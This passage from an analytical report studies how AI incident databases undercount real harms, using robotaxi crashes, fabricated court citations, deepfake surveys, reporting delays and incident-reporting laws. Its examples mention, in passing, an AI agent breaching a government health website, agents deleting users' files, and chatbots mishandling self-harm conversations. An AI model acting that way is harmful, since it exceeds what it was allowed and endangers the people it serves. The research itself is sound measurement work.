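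The amount of news coverage does not closely match the severity of injuries either. The AIID has seven reports about a Waymo that killed a well-known neighbourhood cat in San Francisco, two about a Waymo that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, and 27 about a low-speed collision with a bus in 2016. Novelty and local fame evidently affect coverage a lot, and a model that includes only severity would miss their effect.

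The filings are less useful for testing the effect of distance. Robotaxis operate in a limited number of US cities, so an analyst could compare San Francisco with San Antonio, but not California with Kenya.

California's collision reports suggest that p also varies over time. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* shows zero to four AIID incidents a month from 2019 to early 2025, while companies reported up to 22 collisions a month to the state. The correlation between the two series is only 0.12. With such small counts, chance would weaken the correlation even if p were constant. Still, multiplying the AIID's monthly count by a fixed number would give a poor estimate of that month's collisions.

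NHTSA's record is also incomplete. It covers only the companies named in the order, and since June 2025 they have not had to report some minor crashes that fall below a property damage threshold. It is much less complete for driver-assistance systems in private cars, because the manufacturer may never hear of a crash or learn that the system was on. Matching records is harder because the public files give only the month of each crash and companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the written description. The descriptions also omit details. Among crashes where the company named a police agency elsewhere in the filing, 46% had a description that did not mention the police.

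*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that crash counts don't show which system is riskier, because companies drive different distances in different conditions. This is a serious problem for comparing safety, but calibration requires only a list of crashes that happened.

### Fabricated citations in court filings

Generative AI sometimes invents court decisions, and lawyers and litigants have cited them as real. Charlotin, a Paris-based researcher and law lecturer, maintains a worldwide database of rulings about this. A case usually qualifies only if a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. An opponent's accusation is not normally enough.

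The database has grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) estimated the total at 712 decisions in late December 2025. Charlotin listed 1,398 by early May 2026, and Vaquill (2026), a company blog, reported 2,184 on October 10, 1,492 of them in the United States.

There seems to be no published count of the AIID's entries on fabricated citations, so p is unknown, but it must be fairly low. In spring 2026 the whole AIID had 1,460 incidents, about as many as Charlotin had for fabricated citations alone, so p is roughly equal to the share of AIID entries that concern them. If that share were 5%, the AIID would have 73 such incidents and p would be 5.2%. For p to reach 50%, nearly half of the AIID's entries would have to be about fabricated citations, yet by September 2025 it already had 296 incidents involving deepfakes.

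Charlotin's database also misses many fabricated citations. To be listed, a false citation has to get past the person filing it, and then a judge has to notice it and mention it in a ruling. The database omits it if the parties settle first or the judge ignores it. Stanford CIS's analysis of Charlotin's US cases left out a lawyer whom judges had questioned about hallucinations in his briefs, because the court had not yet issued a written opinion. The errors are common. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a finding that specialized legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, though users presumably catch many of these errors before filing.

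Charlotin counts decisions, not citations or lawsuits. When one litigant in North Carolina cited nine invented cases, Charlotin listed them as a single entry. A lawsuit in which a judge rules twice on fabricated material may appear twice, while AIID editors might combine both rulings into one incident.

An analyst could use this record to test both distance and severity, because each case has a country, a type of user and an outcome. Many outcomes are only warnings, but Alabama's Supreme Court imposed a penalty of $17,200, and a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on nonexistent authorities. If more severe outcomes get more coverage, the AIID should be much more likely to include cases like these than a warning to someone without a lawyer. The analyst would have to separate the effect of the penalty's size from the effect of who the person is, since a judge or prosecutor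 who cites an invented case is newsworthy whatever the penalty.

Distance is harder to test, because Charlotin's own record may be less complete outside the United States. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 rulings on fabricated citations. Charlotin's record includes 800 from the first country and 100 from the second. The AIID includes 40 from the first and 5 from the second, all of which are also in Charlotin's record.

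| | Rulings that exist | In Charlotin's database | In the AIID | Apparent p | True p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer country | 1,000 | 800 | 40 | 5% | 4% |
| Farther country | 1,000 | 100 | 5 | 5% | 0.5% |

The analyst would find no effect of distance, even though a ruling in the nearer country was eight times as likely to enter the AIID. An exhaustive search of one country's court records would show how complete Charlotin's list is for that country. Repeating the search in two or three countries at different distances would make the test much more convincing.

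### A survey of sexual deepfake victims

Many victims of sexual deepfakes never file a complaint, but a survey can still count them. UNICEF's *'Deepfake abuse is abuse'* (2026) reports on a study with INTERPOL and ECPAT, a network against the sexual exploitation of children. Across 11 countries, at least 1.2 million children said that someone had turned images of them into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. In some countries, this was 1 child in 25.

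No AIID count matches this definition, but the database's 296 deepfake incidents give an upper limit. They cover all countries, victims of all ages, and fraud and political fakes as well as sexual images, over more than eight years. Even if every one of them were a sexual deepfake of a child from the surveyed countries and year, there would be only one entry for every 4,000 victims. Jiao and colleagues gathered 1,331 incidents of AI harm to children from the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM, which gives a limit of one for every 900 victims, again counting all kinds of harm and all countries.

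The survey misses children who don't know that a fake image of them exists, and those too ashamed or afraid to tell an interviewer. It may also overcount, because a child could mistake an ordinary edited photograph for an AI deepfake or report something that happened more than a year ago. The 1.2 million is presumably scaled up from a much smaller sample. If interviewers spoke to 1,000 children in a country and 4% reported a deepfake, random variation alone would give a 95% range of about 2.8% to 5.2%. The total also leaves out adults and all countries that weren't surveyed.

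The survey is especially useful for testing a distance model because it measures how common the harm is in each country, so an analyst would not have to assume equal rates. With only 11 countries and few recorded incidents in each, the test could detect only large differences. An analyst could not use the survey to test a severity model, because UNICEF's figures don't show how serious each case was.

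### Why one multiplier can't work

The table shows that the ratio of real to recorded incidents varies from harm to harm, so the ratio for one harm can't simply be applied to a whole database. The figures for investment scams and wrongful arrests come from Mengesha and colleagues, who compared the AIID with fraud complaints to the FBI and with the American Civil Liberties Union's list of wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors.

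| Harm | Fuller record | AIID entries | Cases per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad chatbot responses about self-harm, US, 2025 | about 4 million conversations | 12 | about 330,000 |
| Sexual deepfakes of children, 11 countries, one year | at least 1.2 million victims | at most 296 | at least 4,000 |
| Investment scams involving AI, US, 2025 | about 4,400 complaints | 21 | about 210 |
| Driverless Waymo crashes, 2021–2024 | 455 crashes | about 3 | about 150 |
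| Wrongful arrests, US, 2024 | 2 documented cases | 6 | 0.3 |

Multiplying the AIID's 1,460 incidents by the ratio in the first row gives about 490 million. Using the ratio in the last row gives about 490, fewer than the database already has.

The Civil Liberties Union's list, in the last row, includes only arrests that led to litigation or press coverage, so it depends on some of the same publicity as the AIID and is not a fuller record. The scam complaints are also far from complete. Mengesha and colleagues cite research suggesting that only about 4.8% of fraud victims complain to a government body or the Better Business Bureau. If that rate applied here, the 4,400 complaints would represent about 92,000 victims, and the ratio would be about 4,400 instead of 210.

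Some of the variation reflects real differences in how visible the harms are. A robotaxi crash happens on a public street and the operator has to report it, whereas a conversation with a chatbot is private. The threshold for inclusion also matters, because NHTSA's record has many minor collisions that no newspaper would cover. Restricting Jang's data to crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment would cut the total from 2,450 to 319 and could change the ratio severalfold.

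Much of the rest comes from differences in what each record counts. OpenAI's 0.15% is based on telemetry, which is data a company collects automatically as people use its product. It counts users whose conversations contain certain signs in a given week, so someone with such conversations in ten weeks is counted ten times in a yearly total. A survey counts each person who remembers at least one event in the past year once, however many events there were. An incident database counts events or stories, each of which may have one victim or thousands.

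Converting victims to incidents requires data on the number of victims per incident, which nobody has collected. If one pupil makes fake nude images of 20 classmates, a survey could find 20 victims, but the AIID would probably list one incident. UNICEF's 1.2 million victims would correspond to 60,000 incidents at 20 victims per incident, or 600,000 at two. The choice of ratio alone would change the estimated recording probability tenfold.

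An analyst can instead calibrate each kind of harm separately and add the results. If a database has 30 crashes with a p of 1% and 20 scams with a p of 0.5%, the estimated total is 3,000 + 4,000 = 7,000. Each p must be for the same unit as the entries, and the analyst should repeat the calibration for other countries and periods. The total includes only harms that have a fuller record, so it would leave out wrongful loan rejections.

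## How changing attention and reporting rules alter the counts

A recording probability (p) measured in one year may be wrong for the next. The urban excess in tornado reports took decades to disappear, but a single editor's choice of what to search can shift the contents of an AI incident database within months.

### Three ways for a count to double

Suppose that 2,000 incidents occur in one year, 20% become public (c), and database A captures 25% of those (r). A then has 100 entries, or 5% of all incidents (p). The next year, A has 200 entries. The table shows three possible reasons for the increase. Its last column assumes that a second database, B, collects independently of A and captures a constant share of public incidents.

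| | Incidents that occurred | c | r | Entries in A | Share of B's entries also in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 2,000 | 20% | 25% | 100 | 25% |
| Second year, more harm | 4,000 | 20% | 25% | 200 | 25% |
| Second year, more coverage | 2,000 | 40% | 25% | 200 | 25% |
| Second year, better collection | 2,000 | 20% | 50% | 200 | 50% |

An analyst who still used 5% in the second year would estimate 4,000 incidents in each case, twice the true number in the last two. Comparing A with B would reveal better collection, because A would then contain a larger share of B's entries. The comparison can't distinguish more harm from more coverage, since both increase the number of public incidents that either database could include.

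Collection at the AI Incident Database has clearly changed. The database added 108 incident IDs in three months over the winter and 148 in the three months to the end of July 2026. By mid-November it had added another 210, reaching number 1828. If ID numbers are a fair guide, it was then adding incidents about two-thirds faster than in the previous winter.

Some of the added incidents happened in earlier years. In the spring, Atherton ran concentrated searches of news and fact-checking services in Southeastern Europe for incidents the database had missed, and found scam videos from Croatia and Bulgaria dating from 2023 and 2024. In Atherton's summer list, 47 of the 122 incidents (numbered 1471 to 1592) have dates before 2026.

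Harm may also have increased, because exposure has grown quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies' spending on frontier AI more than quadrupled in 2025. Spending is only a rough measure of use, since prices change too.

### Rising interest and fading novelty

Public interest in AI probably raises c. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports Atherton's view that the rise in AIID incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny. But the rise was uneven. Reports of malicious use have grown eightfold since 2022, and reports of harm from people's interactions with AI, including chatbot-related delusions, rose in 2025. Reports of discrimination and AI-generated misinformation fell that year.

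Discrimination may have become rarer, but it may also have become less newsworthy. Atherton warns against letting present harms become "part of the background noise". Frequent attacks in Burkina Faso similarly dropped out of international headlines.

Familiar kinds of incidents are recorded less often and new kinds more often, which can hide a large increase in harm. Suppose 1,000 deepfake scams occur in one year and 10% enter a database, giving 100 entries. Two years later there are 5,000 scams, but only 2% enter because they are now so familiar, which again gives 100 entries. AI agents also delete people's files in 50 incidents that year, and 40% of these enter because they are new, adding 20 entries. The yearly count has risen by 20%, from 100 to 120, entirely because of file deletions, while the true number of incidents has risen about fivefold, almost entirely because of scams.

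Once a harm is common, journalists may also cover many cases in one story, so the number of database entries can fall while the number of victims rises. A recent AIID entry describes a Taiwanese romance scam ring that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. If the press had reported even a few of those victims separately, the database might have had several entries instead of one.

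### Incidents as a share of AI news

Dividing the number of incidents by the amount of AI news is one way to adjust for growing interest in AI. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), an OECD working paper, sorts the incidents and hazards in AIM into 14 themes, such as synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes take up a growing share of the coverage, others take up a shrinking share, and others attract attention only intermittently.

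A theme's share can shrink without its incidents becoming less frequent. If privacy accounts for 100 of 1,000 entries in one year and 150 of 3,000 in a later year, its share falls from 10% to 5% although the number of privacy entries has risen by half. Because the shares must add up to 100%, a surge in deepfakes reduces the share of every other theme.

The OECD (2026) also compared AIM's incidents with all the AI-related news events the system detects. In a conference presentation in January 2026, it reported that the number of incidents was rising while their share of AI events remained stable. On its live AIM page in November, the OECD states that incidents have "gone down as a share of all AI news". The two statements may refer to different periods, but neither suggests that incidents make up a growing share of AI news.

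A steady share of incidents among the AI events AIM detects is useful evidence against the idea that counts are rising because journalists have turned from other AI stories to stories about harm. It doesn't show whether AI is becoming more dangerous. Suppose AIM detects 300,000 AI events in one year, including 3,000 incidents, and 600,000 in the next, including 6,000 incidents. The share is 1% in both years. AI use, harm and news about AI might all have doubled, or harm might have stayed the same while the press doubled its coverage of everything to do with AI, in which case p doubled.

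The denominator, total AI news, can also change for reasons unrelated to harm. If stories about product launches and investment had raised the second year's total to 900,000, the share of incidents would have fallen to 0.67% even though their number had doubled. Measuring danger per use would require dividing by the amount of AI use.

The share also depends on how AIM's language models classify events. In November, they labelled a plan by the airline Qantas to cut 850 jobs an incident because it involved AI-driven outsourcing. If the OECD adopted a model that treated planned job cuts as hazards, the number of incidents would fall immediately.

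### Why recent months look low

Even when harm and attention stay constant, a database shows too few incidents for the latest months because many have not been added yet. Suppose 100 incidents that start in each month eventually enter the database, half of them within four months and three-quarters within 16. The database would now contain 50 incidents from four months ago and 75 from 16 months ago.

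A chart by start date would show a steady decline that never happened. A chart by record date, the date under which the database lists an incident, would avoid this but partly reflect when the editors were working. Allmendinger and colleagues had to mix the two dates in their main analysis, using the start date for 1,036 of their 1,901 matched incidents and the record date for the other 865, but their results held under either date.

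In *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data*, Razakason, Racek and colleagues (2026) measured these delays by downloading the dataset every Sunday for 11 months and noting when each African event first appeared. The June 30 download listed 445 events for the week beginning June 17, 2024, and by December the count had risen to 870. About 84% of events had appeared after 20 weeks and 90% after 100. The later additions came mostly from bulk uploads of older events from one country, much like the AIID's searches in the Balkans.

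The delays were shorter for deadlier events and tended to be longer for events in countries with more restrictive politics and media. Data for the most recent weeks therefore overrepresent severe events and underrepresent events from those countries. If AI incidents follow the same pattern, a severity or distance model fitted to recent months would count delayed reports as permanently missing. For some AI harms, more severe events could instead appear later, since a death linked to a chatbot may become public only when the family sues.

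Epidemiologists correct for reporting delays by nowcasting. They use past delays to estimate what share of the eventual total has already arrived, then divide the current count by that share. If a database usually has half of a month's eventual total after four months, and it has 60 incidents at that point, the expected total is 120. For AI incidents, the correction would probably be too small, because the delay figures also omit incidents that have not yet arrived. An unusual search of old news would also distort the correction. The expected total includes only incidents that will eventually enter the database, so the analyst still has to divide it by p, the probability that an incident is ever recorded, to estimate how many occurred.

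### Comparing trends instead of totals

Mengesha and colleagues avoid some of these problems by asking whether harm is rising faster than exposure, instead of how much harm there is. Their method begins with a narrowly defined question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm counts and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two periods and classifies the trend:

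| | Harm per exposure falls | Harm per exposure rises |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falls | Receding | Concentrating |

Their argument is that a stable bias cancels out. If n₁ and n₂ are the recorded incidents in the two periods, then

n₂ / n₁ = (N₂ / N₁) × (p₂ / p₁).

When p is the same in both periods, the last factor is 1, and recorded incidents grow at the same rate as real ones. This holds whether p is 50% or 0.5%, so the analyst doesn't need to estimate p.

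If p drifts, the drift goes directly into the result. In the following example, exposure triples.

| Real change in harm per exposure | Change in p | Recorded incidents | Recorded harm per exposure | Classification from the records | Correct classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | None | Up 1.5 times | Halves | Mitigating | Mitigating |
| Halves | Triples | Up 4.5 times | Up by half | Escalating | Mitigating |
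| Doubles | Falls to a quarter | Up 1.5 times | Halves | Mitigating | Escalating |

The first and last rows have identical records, although AI has become safer per use in one and more dangerous in the other. A fall in p to a quarter of its earlier value is large, but smaller than the fall in the deepfake example above, where familiarity reduced p from 10% to 2%.

Mengesha and colleagues prefer other data to news-based counts for their estimates, so changes in news coverage affect their results less. But the share of cases that other data capture can also change over time. They classify self-harm conversations with chatbots as Mitigating because harm per conversation fell to about 56% of its earlier level while such conversations became more common. If the share of bad responses captured by the estimate also fell to 56% of its 2024 level in 2025, there was no real improvement.

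They point to one possible cause of such drift. The estimate applies OpenAI's figures to all chatbots, but OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, so the part of the market covered only by assumption doubled from about 20% to 40%. If the other chatbots improved more slowly than ChatGPT, the estimate overstates the fall in harm per conversation.

To allow for uncertainty, an analyst gives each of the four estimates a range, and a program draws many random values from those ranges and counts how often each classification results. For the self-harm case, the result was Mitigating in 59% of draws, Unclassifiable in 32% and Escalating in 10%. An analyst who suspects that p has drifted can widen the ranges, which usually makes Unclassifiable more frequent, but the program can't detect drift on its own.

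Mengesha and colleagues abstain when experts can't agree on a range or when the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude, such as from 100 incidents to 20,000. They judged cyberattacks and deepfake scams unclassifiable, partly because attackers don't announce themselves and failed attacks go unreported. This rule is sensible for AI incidents, where the plausible range will often be that wide, but it means the method gives no answer for deepfake scams, one of the most frequently recorded harms.

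### What mandatory reports would add

An analyst could measure how p changes by checking each year how many of the incidents that companies must report by law also appear in a news-based database. Suppose companies report 120 serious incidents in one year and 150 in the next, and the database includes 18 and 45 of them. For this type of incident, p has risen from 15% to 30%. If the database has 20 such incidents in total in the first year and 50 in the second, the estimated true numbers are 20 / 0.15 = 133 and 50 / 0.30 = 167. The estimate rises by 25%, while the database count rises by 150%. With so few matches, the random error in the change in p is about 25%, so the analyst could detect a doubling but not a small drift.

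Existing laws would supply only part of such a list. The table follows Mengesha and colleagues' description as of May 2026.

| Law | Who reports | What qualifies | Must anyone publish the reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems, to national authorities | "Serious incidents" | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", to the EU AI Office | "Serious incidents" | No |
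| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier AI developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier AI developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control | No |

California enacted an AI-specific reporting mandate, SB 53, in September 2025. Mengesha and colleagues found none elsewhere, but Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also count a Chinese regulation from August 2023. It requires companies that provide generative AI services to report "illegal content" to the government, which is a different category from harm. After an OpenAI agent breached a government health website, Australia's prime minister announced an AI regulator that will require rapid incident reporting, according to an AIM entry from November 2026.

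The EU's rules are the broadest of these, but Mengesha and colleagues note that the definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would consider serious. The two American laws exclude nearly everything in the AIID, and would not normally cover a false arrest, a deepfake scam or a robotaxi collision. If the few companies covered by these laws report five events in a year and the AIID has two of them, p is 40%, with a 95% range of about 5% to 85%. Even a precise figure would apply only to disasters and security failures at a few famous companies, and these are probably among the best-covered AI incidents.

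Secrecy is the other obstacle, because outside researchers can't match reports to database entries without seeing the reports. A published total would not be enough, since it doesn't show how many incidents are on both lists. A regulator could solve this without naming any company by looking up each reported case in the AIID, which is public, and publishing only the number of matches for each year and type of harm.

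Publishing the filings in full would help researchers in other ways but would add a new bias to the estimate. Journalists would write about the filings, and database editors would probably import them. This copying would increase the overlap between the lists and make p appear higher than it is for incidents that companies did not have to report. To avoid this, an analyst would have to count only matches that were in the database before the filing became public.

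Companies may also fail to report. Wei and Heim point out that a system meant for learning from failures can conflict with one meant for punishing them, since the prospect of fines discourages people from reporting. Aviation addresses this partly by having many reporting channels. A study they cite estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most of the reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic service employees supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that also came from other sources.

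Insurance claims could provide another such channel for AI. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers build a shared incident database from public data and policyholders' private records. It could include ordinary business losses far below the thresholds in California and New York. But insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from some policies, so the number of claims could fall even as losses rise.
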